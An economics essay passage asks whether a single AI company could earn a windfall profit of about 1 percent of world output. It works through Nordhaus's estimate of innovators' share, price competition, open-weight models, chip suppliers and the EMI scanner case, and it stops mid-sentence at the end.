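### Why electricity made no one company that rich

Electricity seems like a better candidate for a windfall than phones or oil because almost every industry uses it. O'Keefe and colleagues call such inventions general-purpose technologies, a rare class that can transform many sectors at once, in which they also include the computer and the internal combustion engine. Demand for such a technology doesn't saturate the way demand for phones does.

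Many firms sell electricity, on which the world now spends roughly 3 percent of GWP, about as much as on oil. When Thomas Edison's main light bulb patent expired in 1894, other companies were already making lamps, generators and motors. Power companies mostly served one city or region, and governments came to regulate their prices or own them outright.

Users of electric motors gained more than the sellers did. Factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with a motor on each machine could put the machines wherever the work required, and their output per worker rose. The change took decades, partly because owners often had to rebuild the factory first. Competition between factories then passed much of the gain on to their customers.

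O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that the wealth from factory machinery, steam power and railways at first went to only a few countries and individuals. This could happen without any company earning a windfall. Railways made some owners extremely rich, but there were many railway companies, and the owners' fortunes built up over decades.

### Nordhaus's estimate of what innovators keep

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, tries to measure how much of the value of new technology goes to the firms that introduce it. The title refers to Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who described how new products and methods destroy old businesses. Schumpeterian profits are the economic profits innovators earn, meaning what they make beyond a normal return on their investment and risk.

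The model starts with a firm that finds a cheaper way to make something. Suppose everyone makes a product for $100 and one firm learns to make it for $90. The firm can keep some of the $10 as profit, and the rest goes to buyers through a lower price. Nordhaus calls the share the firm keeps at the start its appropriability. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) explains that this share varies greatly between industries. Drug companies have strong patents and may keep a large share. Better methods of weather forecasting are public knowledge, so hardly anyone can charge extra for them.

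The firm's share then shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the method or find a way around the patent, and better products appear. In the model, the share falls at a constant yearly rate.

Since firms innovate all the time, their profits in any year come partly from this year's innovations and partly from what is left of the earlier ones. Adding these up gives

M = a × h ÷ (d − h)

M is Schumpeterian profit as a share of sales, a is the share of a new saving that innovators keep at first, h is the yearly growth in productivity from innovation, and d is the yearly rate at which the kept share shrinks. The denominator includes h because costs used to be higher, so an old saving of 1 percent was worth more money than a new one. Strictly, the formula gives profit as a share of costs, but the difference is negligible for small margins.

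Nordhaus applied the model to American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If innovators kept most of the gains from faster productivity growth, profits would rise and prices would fall relatively little, whereas if they kept almost nothing, prices would fall about as fast as costs. He estimated a at 7 percent and d at 20 percent. Productivity in this sector grew by a little over 1 percent a year. With h at 1.3 percent, the formula gives an M of about 0.5 percent, so Schumpeterian profits were about half a cent per dollar of output.

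The commonly quoted figure of 2.2 percent is a capture rate, the share of an innovation's total value that the innovator keeps as profit. It is lower than the 7 percent the innovator captures at first because the innovator's profits shrink while the benefits to everyone else continue. Suppose an innovation saves the economy $1 billion a year forever. The innovator earns $70 million a year at first, about $26 million a year after five years, and $350 million in total.

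To compare that with an endless stream of savings, we have to discount later money, or count it as worth less. If r is the yearly discount rate, a simple version of the capture rate is a × r ÷ (r + d). With Nordhaus's two estimates, this comes to 2.2 percent when r is about 9 percent.

Nordhaus used the result to explain why American companies earned so little. The after-tax profits of non-financial corporations averaged 5.9 percent of their capital a year over four decades, about the same as the cost of capital, even though those profits include any gains from monopoly and innovation. He found that Schumpeterian profits added only 0.19 percentage points a year to the return on capital, with capital valued at what it would cost to replace.

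He also applied it to the technology bubble of the late 1990s. Shares in computer, software and telecommunications companies rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. By his calculation, a rise that large would make sense if innovators could capture 90 percent of the gains from much faster productivity growth in those industries. Estimates from the American economy as a whole implied a rise of about $400 billion. Nordhaus suggested that investors had overestimated the share of value these companies could keep. According to NBER, rivals could enter the new industries easily, and information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy.

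### What is wrong with 2.2 percent

The number counts only Schumpeterian profits, which leave out normal returns. Customers also pay for the innovator's costs and an ordinary profit on its investment. The popular reading, that innovators are badly underpaid, overlooks these payments. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on an economics blog, describes society as paying only $2.20 for every $100 of benefit. Leaving out normal returns matters because a windfall profit can consist entirely of them.

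The number is also less precise than it looks. An economist writing on Econlib (2004) doubted the exact figure and said a range would be better, though he didn't know what the range should be. He wasn't very surprised that the number was low, because corporate profits were only about 10 to 15 percent of GDP, and much of that was the return on ordinary plant and equipment.

The simple version of the capture rate is sensitive to its assumptions. It falls from 2.2 percent to 0.9 percent if the discount rate is 3 percent instead of 9 percent, and rises to about 3.3 percent if the innovator's share shrinks by 10 percent a year instead of 20 percent. All three rates are small, so the main finding holds, but the 2.2 percent estimate is less precise than its decimal place suggests.

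It's also hard to know which productivity growth to count. Some of it comes from public research, better schools, or workers moving to more productive firms, and crediting these gains to private innovators makes the innovators' share look too small. Studies of particular inventions have found larger private gains. In 1977, Edwin Mansfield and colleagues examined 17 industrial innovations and found a median yearly return of 25 percent to the innovating firms and 56 percent to society. The ratio of these returns suggests that the firms captured far more than 2.2 percent of the value, though it isn't itself a capture rate.

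The most serious problem with applying Nordhaus's figure to windfalls is that it is an average for a whole economy, while a windfall needs only one company. An average of 2.2 percent could come from a hundred equally valuable innovations if one innovator captured half the value of its innovation and the other 99 each captured about 1.7 percent.

Nvidia may be such a case. Its economic profit is roughly $180 billion a year, or about 0.55 percent of American output. Nordhaus's estimates imply that Schumpeterian profits in American business outside farming were about 0.5 percent of that sector's output. So, relative to the American economy, Nvidia alone earns about as much as those estimates imply for all innovators together. The comparison is loose, since Nvidia sells all over the world and the data end in 2001, but it shows that a past average does not limit what one company can earn.

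The lower the capture rate, the more valuable an innovation must be to produce a windfall. If a company keeps 7 percent of the value, Nordhaus's estimate for a new innovation, the innovation has to be worth about 14 percent of GWP a year, or $18 trillion. If the company keeps half, 2 percent of GWP is enough.

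## The case that an AI company could earn it

Human labour is one of the very few things worth the $18 trillion a year that a typical innovator would have to create to earn a windfall. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, estimates that workers, including the self-employed, earn a little over half of world output from their work. Half of world output would be $64 trillion in 2026.

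The argument that an AI company could earn a windfall profit depends on three expectations: AI systems will take over a large part of this work, one company will sell a large share of those systems, and it will charge a high price for them.

### Wages instead of software budgets

The market for business software is too small to produce a windfall. The research firms Gartner and IDC forecast that it will be $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion in 2030, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, an analyst's newsletter. That is about 1 percent of 2026 GWP, so a company that sold all the business software in the world, and had no costs, would barely reach the threshold. An AI company faces the same limit as long as its customers pay out of their software budgets. But if its system can do a job the customer would otherwise pay a person to do, the customer can pay out of the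 wage bill, and the world's wage bill is about fifty times larger than the business software market.

A company selling a system that can do most kinds of work would not run out of customers the way smartphone makers did. Unlike the old power companies, it could also sell anywhere in the world through the cloud, so geography would not limit its market power (Carvalho, *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, 2025). Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, adds that when machines took over manual tasks in the industrial revolution, people moved into work that needed more thought. If AI does the thinking too, displaced workers may find no better work to move into.

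Software alone can't do all of this work, because much of it is physical. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026) estimates white-collar wages at about $30 trillion a year worldwide and $9 trillion in the United States, though Graylin, a technology executive, thinks AI developers will not capture that money. Without capable robots, the market is therefore less than half of all labour income, but still more than twenty times the size of the business software market.

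### What a windfall would take

Suppose that labour income is half of GWP and that AI does a fifth of the work behind it. Customers pay the AI companies half of what the same work used to cost in wages. One company makes half of these sales and keeps 40 percent of its revenue as profit before tax. Its profit as a share of GWP is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.01

or exactly 1 percent. In 2026 dollars, AI does work that used to cost $12.8 trillion, customers pay $6.4 trillion for it, and the company has revenue of $3.2 trillion and a profit of $1.28 trillion. These numbers are easy to multiply and nobody has forecast them. If only office work is open to AI, a fifth of all labour income is more than two fifths of Graylin's $30 trillion.

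The table shows what happens to the profit when one or two of the assumptions change.

| Change from the example | Profit as a share of GWP | Profit in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $1.28 trillion |
| AI does two fifths of the work | 2% | $2.56 trillion |
| AI does a tenth of the work | 0.5% | $640 billion |
| Customers pay a tenth of the old wage cost | 0.2% | $256 billion |
| The company has a quarter of the market | 0.5% | $640 billion |
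| The profit margin is 20 percent | 0.5% | $640 billion |
| A quarter of the market and a 20 percent margin | 0.25% | $320 billion |

In the last row, AI has replaced a fifth of the world's paid work, and the company has a quarter of the market and a 20 percent margin, which would be an excellent result in most industries. It sells $1.6 trillion a year, more than twice Walmart's revenue, yet its profit is about the same share of GWP as Nvidia's at its latest quarterly rate. AI could therefore transform the economy without any company coming near a windfall profit.

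The example also keeps GWP fixed at $128 trillion. If all the displaced workers found new jobs at their old pay, world output and the threshold would both be about a tenth higher, and the same $1.28 trillion would be about 0.9 percent of GWP.

Enough computing capacity would also have to exist. The company's costs in the example are $1.92 trillion a year. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use about 325,000 Nvidia processors and the surrounding equipment, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the amended filing for the rocket and AI company's first public sale of shares. That is about $46,000 per processor per year, so $1.92 trillion would rent roughly 42 million processors if the company in the example spent nothing on research or staff. Cape Fear Advisors, reconstructing how SpaceX sized the market for AI computing, estimates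 that the world will have about 126 million AI processors in 2030, so the company would need a third of them.

For a worker who costs $60,000 a year, the company in the example charges $30,000 and spends $18,000. At Anthropic's price, $18,000 pays for about 3,400 hours on one processor. A full-time employee works around 2,000 hours a year, so a processor would have to do an hour of that person's work in about an hour and forty minutes. Better chips and more efficient models would make this easier, and tasks that need long chains of reasoning would make it harder.

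### How one company could take half the market

Developing a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and each extra use adds only the cost of computing. Suppose a model costs $100 billion a year to develop, and running it costs $10,000 a year for each worker it replaces. A company that replaces 100 million workers has a total cost of $11,000 per worker. A rival with the same development cost that replaces only 5 million has a total cost of $30,000 per worker. The larger company can charge $25,000 per worker and make a good profit, while the smaller one would lose money at that price.

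That arithmetic rules out twenty equal competitors but not two. Two companies with 50 million workers each would have costs of $12,000 per worker, only 9 percent more than a monopolist's. As the market grows, the development cost matters less, and there is room for more companies.

The economist John Sutton showed in 1991 why a larger market may not support more companies. In some industries, customers switch to whichever product is better, and a company can improve its product by spending more on research or advertising. As the market grows, spending more becomes worthwhile, so competing becomes more expensive and the number of companies stays small. AI development looks like such an industry, as long as customers keep wanting the most capable model. But the spending that keeps rivals out also reduces the winner's profit. A company that had to spend $1 trillion a year on research to keep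 half the market would probably have a low profit margin.

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, a Brookings working paper by Vipra and Korinek (2023), argues that the market for the most capable general-purpose models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply it more cheaply than several. Their 2025 article in *Economic Policy* describes strong economies of scale alongside fierce competition between the leading developers. They treat concentration as a risk for competition authorities to prevent, and don't predict that one developer will earn any particular share of world output.

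A company that sells one model to many industries has a further advantage. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a machine-learning system may apply what it learns in one field to tasks in another, so data from one business raises the value of a neighbouring one. A company that serves hospitals, insurers and law firms could then build a better product for each than a specialist could. This makes it more promising than an ordinary conglomerate, whose businesses usually gain little from each other's data.

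The 2020 report qualifies this argument. If skills don't transfer well, or specialised systems are more efficient, each industry might end up with its own monopoly. Each monopoly would then face the limit that held back Apple, a market too small for a windfall even at a high share. Owning a lot of data would also be less of an advantage if systems learned from less of it or privacy laws restricted its use. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes AI as lowering barriers to entry for newcomers while also strengthening dominant companies.

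Customers may improve a product by using it. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a loop in which more users provide more data, more data improves the model, and a better model attracts more users. Several companies can coexist unless the ratio of this loop's strength to the rate at which data loses its value passes a critical level, when the market tips towards one company. The paper argues that the ratio was low when developers trained mostly on public text, which everyone could get, and that it rose as they came to rely on people's ratings of a model's answers and on data that models generate.

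If that is right, a monopoly could emerge without anyone breaking competition law, and the paper proposes a data tax or compulsory data sharing to prevent it. But the critical value comes from the paper's model, and whether the real industry is above or below it depends on the model's assumptions. The loop also weakens if rivals can learn from the answers a leader's product gives.

### A lead that grows

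In most industries, rivals eventually catch up with the leader. AI might be different because AI systems can help build the next generation. Carvalho describes this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, mainly as a danger to human control, and notes that companies have huge financial incentives to start it. The loop could also help a leading company keep its market share.

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and AI makes each one's research four times faster once it reaches a certain point. The follower still gets there six months after the leader, but by then the leader has made another two years' worth of progress at the old pace. The follower's product is now much further behind, and customers who need the best system have a stronger reason to pay the leader.

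The lead would grow in time as well if the leader used its profits to buy more processors than the follower could afford. It would shrink if the follower copied the leader's methods, hired its staff or rented its model. To earn a windfall, the leader has to sell its best system to a large part of the economy, and a rival that can buy access can use the system in its own research. A leader that keeps its best system to itself protects its lead but gives up the revenue, at least for a while.

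A larger gap in ability doesn't always bring in more money. If two systems can both process an insurance claim correctly, the customer has no reason to pay extra for the one that can also prove new theorems. The argument for a windfall is strongest for work where being slightly better is very valuable, such as drug discovery or trading, and weakest for routine office work, which makes up a large part of the wage bill.

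### Charging just under the wage

A company that sells the only adequate substitute for a worker can base its price on the worker's wage instead of its own costs. If the worker costs $60,000 a year and the AI system costs $18,000 to run, a sole seller could charge $54,000. The customer still saves $6,000, and the seller earns a margin of 67 percent, about what Nvidia earns on its chips now. The margin can be this high because the seller loses few customers when it raises its price, since they have nothing to switch to except people.

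The price has a much larger effect on profit than on revenue. In the worked example, customers pay 50 cents for work that used to cost a dollar in wages, and the company spends 30 cents doing it. If it could charge 80 cents, with the same costs, the same amount of work and the same half of the market, its profit would rise from 1 percent of GWP to 2.5 percent. If competition pushed the price down by a third, to about 33 cents, its profit would fall by five sixths, to about 0.17 percent. The argument for a windfall therefore depends heavily on rivals being worse, and not only on AI being useful.

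Even a monopolist would have trouble charging the full amount. Wages differ greatly between jobs, so the company would want to charge a law firm more than a call centre for the same model. It could sell different versions, as software companies do, but a law firm would look for ways to use the cheaper one. Wages may also fall. If AI displaces many bookkeepers, the remaining ones will probably accept lower pay, which lowers the maximum the AI company can charge for bookkeeping.

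A company with a large market share can't necessarily charge such prices. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on choke points in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration is not a reliable measure of market power. A company may have most of the sales because it is more efficient, and it may lose them if it raises its price. Half of the market is worth far less to a company if rivals can match its price than if it can charge just under the wage.

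### Who holds this view, and how strongly

The idea of sharing such a profit goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he suggested that AI companies adopt a "windfall clause" under which profits above a very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year, would go to all of humanity. A trillion dollars was then about 1.25 percent of gross world product. He thought that any given company was extremely unlikely to earn so much, so the promise would cost it almost nothing. The clause was insurance against a possible intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability far beyond the human level.

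O'Keefe and colleagues take the same position with more economic argument. They think it plausible that AI will give a few companies very large shares of important markets, and they cite surveys in which AI researchers gave human-level AI a better than one in four chance of arriving within three decades. They call the windfall itself a low-probability event. The two views are compatible because a concentrated industry is still several steps away from one company earning profits equal to 1 percent of GWP. They also expect automation to move income from wages to the owners of companies, which would increase total profits but not determine which company earns them.

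Carvalho goes furthest in describing how one group of companies could come to dominate the world economy. In his scenario, governments that want growth and fear falling behind other countries give AI companies a separate, lighter set of laws, which makes it easier for those companies to buy others. The AI sector then absorbs industries such as energy and logistics, which Carvalho calls an "AI black hole". Because AI matters for national security, the companies become partners of the state. In the end they control a large part of the world's thinking work and can threaten whole countries by cutting off access.

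Under the Windfall Clause's definition, a company could reach the threshold by buying other companies, without earning unusually high profits from AI. The buyer adds each company's profit to its own. If it pays with new shares, it owes no interest on the purchase, so the added profit counts in full even if the buyer paid a fair price and gained nothing from the deal. The limits are then how much the company can buy and whether competition authorities allow it, which is why Carvalho wants competition policy to aim to limit the accumulation of economic control.

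He calls the scenario a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and gives no estimate of any company's profit. The concentration depends on advanced AI continuing to need large capital spending and proprietary knowledge, so it would not happen if catching up with the best models became easy and cheap. The scenario has several winners, in Silicon Valley and China. It has no growth boom, since he thinks world output could shrink dramatically if machines replace people, which would also lower the 1 percent threshold.

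A concentration of wealth among AI companies in general would not be enough. *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova's essay for the Windfall Trust, which works on ways to share the gains from AI, describes a scenario, not a forecast, in which wealth collects in AI developers, cloud providers, chipmakers and large companies that use AI to replace staff. Suppose these companies together earned an extra 5 percent of GWP, an enormous change in who gets the world's income. If twenty companies shared it equally, each would get 0.25 percent and owe nothing at the Clause's higher rates.

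### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion market

SpaceX has published the largest estimate of the opportunity. It merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, and in its filing that spring it estimated its total addressable market, the revenue it would have if it won every possible customer, at $28.5 trillion. The estimate excludes China and Russia. SpaceX called this market the largest in human history, and the figure is only slightly less than the yearly output of the United States, according to Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026).

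Only $370 billion of the total is for space, and $1.6 trillion is for internet and mobile connections. AI accounts for the other $26.5 trillion:

| Part of the AI market | SpaceX's estimate |
|---|---|
| Enterprise applications | $22.7 trillion |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| Consumer subscriptions | $760 billion |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion |

Graylin argues that worldwide spending on information technology and software is only $5 trillion to $6 trillion, so the rest of the enterprise figure must be what SpaceX expects from replacing white-collar workers. Cape Fear Advisors instead traces the figure to a report by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. The organisation measured the world's digital economy at about $22.7 trillion, counting all activity that relies on digital technology or gains significantly from it.

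The second explanation is more convincing because the two figures match and SpaceX lists the report among its sources. The digital economy in this sense includes online shopping, telecommunications, digital banking and much else that no software company could sell. SpaceX's number is therefore weak evidence about how much labour AI can replace, and its closeness to Graylin's estimate of white-collar wages is a coincidence. SpaceX warns investors not to give its market estimates "undue weight".

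Even a correct estimate of the market would be a poor guide to profit. At a margin of 40 percent, SpaceX would need $3.2 trillion in sales, about 11 percent of the market it claims, to earn a windfall. Its AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, a thousandth of that amount, and an operating loss of about $6.4 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

SpaceX argues that it would keep the money because cheaper computing lets it train better models, and better models attract more users, which strengthens its lead. It expects to make computing cheaper by designing its own chips and, from as early as 2028, by putting data centres in orbit, where solar power is almost constant. A cost advantage raises profit only while rivals can't match it, and in the same filing SpaceX describes the AI industry as highly competitive and warns of new, well-funded competitors.

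The clearest sign so far of SpaceX's advantage in computing is its contract with Anthropic. At the full rate, the contract brings in $15 billion a year, almost five times what SpaceX's whole AI business earned in 2025. SpaceX gets that money for renting data centres to a competitor, which uses them to run its own models for its own customers.

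## The case that rivals, suppliers and customers would get the money

Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year to use its data centres. Some economists expect most of the money in AI to pass through the companies that build the models to someone else in this way. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in their May 2026 essay *Three theses on AI value capture* that AI developers have customers who can change provider instantly and suppliers who each have a monopoly on something the developers need. They expect competition to keep AI prices low, makers of chips and memory to collect much of the profit, and organisations that learn to use AI well to gain the most in the long run.

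### How two equal sellers drive the price down to cost

In the earlier example, a worker costs $60,000 a year and an AI system does the same job for $18,000 in running costs. Suppose that 100 million such jobs are open to AI and that two companies sell equally good systems. If both charge $54,000 a year per job, they split the market and each earns a windfall profit of $1.8 trillion a year (50 million jobs at $36,000 each).

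But either company could do better by charging $53,000. Every customer would switch to that company, and it would earn 100 million times $35,000, or $3.5 trillion, while its rival earned nothing. The rival would then charge $52,000, and the cuts would continue until the price reached $18,000, below which each sale would lose money. At that price, customers would save $4.2 trillion and neither company would earn anything above its running costs. If each also spent $100 billion a year on developing its model, each would lose $100 billion.

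The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described this kind of price war in 1883. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) applies the same logic to AI developers. In what it calls the commodity trap, competition from free models pushes prices towards the cost of running them, while developers still spend enormous sums on computing and staff.

### What stops the price war

The example assumes that customers can switch for free, that each company can serve the whole market, and that the two systems are equally good. Prices stay higher if any of these assumptions is false.

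Suppose each company has enough computing capacity for only 40 million jobs. Customers want 100 million, so each company sells all it can and would gain nothing by cutting its price. Both can keep charging $54,000, and each earns $1.44 trillion before development costs. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* models the AI market with capacity limits of this kind, which keep prices above cost even when competition is intense.

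Switching costs have a similar effect. If moving to another provider costs a customer the equivalent of $5,000 a year per job, the current provider can charge $23,000 before anyone leaves. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think these costs are tiny, because a company that buys AI through a programming interface can switch by changing a setting. Taboga (2026), an economist at the Bank of Italy, thinks they are substantial. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, he points out that customers build up conversation histories, connect AI agents to their own software and tune their tests to one model's habits. They also buy a service rather than a bare model, and a bank or hospital, for example, needs a supplier that will accept legal liability. But he doesn't think these barriers are permanent, and cites a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude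 to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

The most important exception is a better product. Suppose that one company's system is worth the full $60,000 per job, while the other makes mistakes that people have to correct, so customers value it at less. If the weaker company sells at its running cost, the leader can charge up to

leader's price = rival's price + (value of the leader's system − value of the rival's system)

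This holds as long as the rival's system is worth at least what it costs to run. If it's worth less, nobody buys it, and the leader competes only with the worker. The table assumes both systems cost $18,000 to run and the leader wins all 100 million jobs.

| Value of the rival's system per job | Most the leader can charge per job | Leader's profit before development costs |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $18,000 | nothing |
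| $57,000 | $21,000 | $300 billion |
| $50,000 | $28,000 | $1 trillion |
| $40,000 | $38,000 | $2 trillion |
| $18,000 or less | $60,000 | $4.2 trillion |

To earn $1.28 trillion after spending $100 billion on development, the leading company needs an advantage worth $13,800 per job, or 23 percent of the wage. An advantage worth 5 percent of the wage would be valuable but would fall far short of a windfall.

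### Free models as a price ceiling

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Any company with enough chips can therefore sell access to it. These companies closely resemble Bertrand's equal sellers, and none of them has to recover the cost of training, so the price of access falls towards the cost of renting the chips.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that this limits what the leading labs can charge. Even if the labs tacitly agreed to raise prices, many customers would move to a less capable but much cheaper model. They report that the most used Chinese model cost $1.15 per million output tokens (the word fragments that developers bill for), against $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But if customers still pay more than twenty times as much for the expensive model, the limit must be well above the cheaper model's price. Under the formula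 above, the leader can charge the price of the cheaper model plus whatever its lead is worth.

Developers have commercial reasons to give models away. A company that controls something scarce, such as computing power or access to customers, gains when the other things its customers need with it become cheaper. Taboga compares open-weight models with the open-source software of the 1990s, which established companies first saw as a mortal threat. Microsoft ended up supporting the free operating system Linux on its cloud service, and Oracle acquired the developer of the free database MySQL. Taboga concludes that free models move profits to other parts of the industry rather than eliminating them.

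Taboga finds some support in share prices. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. Between the closes of July 15 and July 17, shares in two Chinese companies that mainly sell models fell sharply, Zhipu AI by 35 percent and MiniMax by 17 percent. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large other businesses, lost about 1 percent each. He doesn't claim that the release caused these falls, since there was also war news and a wider fall in chip shares on those days. But the pattern is what one would expect if companies that mainly sell models were the most exposed to new competitors.

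### Spending the profits on the next model

A lab with a lead can charge more than its running costs, but Garicano and Saa-Requejo think it would have to spend the difference to stay ahead. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a leading model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, a developer that spends $10 billion on a training run this year would spend about $330 billion in four years. If it stopped spending, rivals would catch up and the price war would begin.

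Companies generally deduct research spending from that year's profit, so heavy research spending can keep a lab below the windfall threshold. A lab with $2 trillion in revenue, $600 billion in running costs and $1.2 trillion in research spending would report a profit of $200 billion, less than a sixth of a windfall. Graylin adds that the labs raise each other's costs by bidding for the same chips, while revenue per token falls.

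Rising costs could also keep most rivals out, as in the industries Sutton studied, and a company with no rivals left could cut its research spending without losing customers. The argument therefore depends on several rivals being able to afford to keep competing, or on free models staying close enough behind the leader to compete in their place.

### EMI and the CT scanner

Garicano and Saa-Requejo's example is EMI, a British electronics and music company. In the early 1970s its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CT scanner, which uses X-rays to make images of slices of the body. EMI brought it to the United States in 1973 and sold scanners for $300,000 to $600,000 each. Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize in 1979, but by 1980 EMI had needed a rescue. Garicano and Saa-Requejo say this was because it had put all its revenue from the invention into staying ahead.

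Other accounts agree that EMI failed quickly. According to the National Academies Press, EMI lost its lead within six years of entering the American market and had left the business by the eighth. Thorn, another British company, took over EMI in 1979, according to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history.

Accounts differ about why EMI lost its lead in scanners. Prospect's *Scanner in the works* points to weak patent protection in America, where the government also tried to slow orders for the scanner. It also criticises EMI's management, which bought Blackpool Tower and a restaurant chain and for some time left the medical business without a full-time head. The economist David Teece made EMI his main example in a 1986 article on why innovators often lose to imitators. According to *Appropriability and Firm Strategy*, he argued that EMI lacked complementary assets, the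 other things a company needs to make money from an invention, such as a sales network and technical support. Technicare had overtaken EMI by 1978, and General Electric, which already sold X-ray equipment to hospitals, soon overtook Technicare.

EMI's case therefore supports the idea of a reinvestment trap less strongly than the idea that customer relationships can be worth more than an invention. AI labs that sell directly to millions of users are less exposed than EMI was to losing out to companies with better customer relationships.

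### Owners of chips, memory, power and customers

Garicano and Saa-Requejo's second thesis is that the suppliers of AI hardware have the power that the labs lack. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has limited capacity on its N3 production process. AI chips used 9 percent of that capacity in 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects them to use 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. A newcomer could not quickly match the multi-year contracts that Nvidia and the large cloud companies have with TSMC and the memory makers.

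The shortage stops the labs from undercutting each other, but it also makes them compete for chips. In the example with limited capacity, each job brings in $36,000 more than it costs to run. Either lab would gain by outbidding the other for more chips, so they would bid the price up, the reverse of Bertrand's price war, until nearly all of the $36,000 went to the chips' owners.

Some suppliers have charged less than they could. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, reported in May that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year, while Nvidia and TSMC had barely raised theirs. It calls TSMC's restraint a strategic error. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think these suppliers are holding prices down to help the market grow and collect more later. Either way, part of the labs' profit depends on suppliers choosing to charge less than they could.

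Which input is scarce also changes over time. According to Nishball and colleagues, investors favoured Nvidia in 2023, the power companies Vistra and GE Vernova in 2024, and memory makers in 2025. Chip and memory makers can eventually build more factories, but land with a large power connection is harder to add, so its owners may keep their advantage longer.

Companies that already have the customers can also take a share of the profits. Many businesses buy Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock. Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimate that the operating margin of Amazon's cloud business rose by 2.13 percentage points in one quarter, mainly because customers spent more on Claude.

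A supplier could still earn a windfall. At $36,000 a job, the owners of the chips would receive $2.9 trillion from the 80 million jobs in the example, which would be more than two windfall profits if one company owned all the chips. But Nvidia needs TSMC and the memory makers as much as the labs need Nvidia, so several companies would divide the money.

### What users keep

Garicano and Saa-Requejo's third thesis is that a slightly cleverer model adds little value in most work. Their example is a tax authority that wants AI to flag suspected fraud. Existing models can compare declarations and spot anomalies, but officials must justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and better models help only a little with that. The United States spent $27 billion under a 2009 law to digitise hospital records, and more than a decade later doctors spent about half their day filling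 them in. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the gains to go to organisations that manage to redesign their work.

Even those organisations may not keep the gains for long, because they compete too. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), a theoretical paper, cheaper computing always raises the model provider's profit and benefits consumers, but it can reduce the profits of the companies between them. When adapting a model to a particular use becomes cheaper, these companies spend more on competing with each other.

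Graylin makes the broadest version of this argument in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*. He says many lab leaders and investors believe that the first lab to reach AGI would capture roughly the whole white-collar wage bill. That belief fails in the price war above because a lab's revenue depends on what its rivals charge, not on the wages customers used to pay. AI replaces $6 trillion in wages, but the two labs collect $1.8 trillion and spend all of it on running costs, while users keep the other $4.2 trillion.

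Graylin argues that the benefits go to users, citing a study of 51 successful AI projects that he wrote with two co-authors. The median productivity gain was 71 percent where AI handled most cases alone and passed difficult ones to people, and 30 percent where people had to approve its work. He concludes that the organisation matters more than the model and that the customer keeps the gain. The study supports the first conclusion more clearly than the second. It measures the size of the gain, but a lab without rivals could raise its price to take more of it.

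Graylin also expects competition to pass the savings on to consumers. If AI lets bakeries make ten times as much bread, a $4 loaf will eventually cost about 40 cents. If prices fell like this in enough industries, world output in dollars could shrink even as people consumed more, and the windfall threshold would shrink with it. However, he expects central banks to resist such a fall in prices.

His historical example is Cisco, which makes networking equipment for the internet. It became the most valuable company in the world in March 2000, lost more than 85 percent of its market value in the crash that followed, and did not return to its peak share price until December 2025. Its revenue kept growing and its profits recovered, so the example is stronger evidence that investors overpaid for the shares than that rivals or customers took Cisco's profits.

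Graylin expects demand for AI to level off, as energy use per person did in rich countries. He thinks most users will not need the best models for everyday tasks such as summarising documents, and compares these models to supercars in a world that mostly runs on buses and mopeds.

### Countries that import AI

Users keep the savings only if AI providers compete. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) use a deliberately simple theoretical model to study a country that has to buy its AI from a foreign monopolist.

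The country has two sectors. In the first, many firms sell slightly different products and can replace their less skilled workers with AI. The second, which could be care or other personal services, hires the displaced workers, but each additional worker adds less output, so their wages fall. The monopolist can charge each firm an access fee and a usage fee on every unit it produces.

If the provider charges a low price, production costs fall, new firms enter with more products, and under mild conditions the country as a whole gains, though displaced workers may lose. Raising the price above the competitive level makes the country worse off because the usage fee makes products more expensive, the access fee reduces the number of firms that can survive, and both fees send money abroad.

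In standard trade models, a higher AI price helps the workers AI replaces, because firms use less AI and rehire some of them. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a firm either automates the work or doesn't, so a moderate price increase brings no jobs back. Displaced workers can lose when AI arrives and again when its price rises, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". The result is less certain if the second sector needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions.

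They express the change in the country's welfare as a product of three terms:

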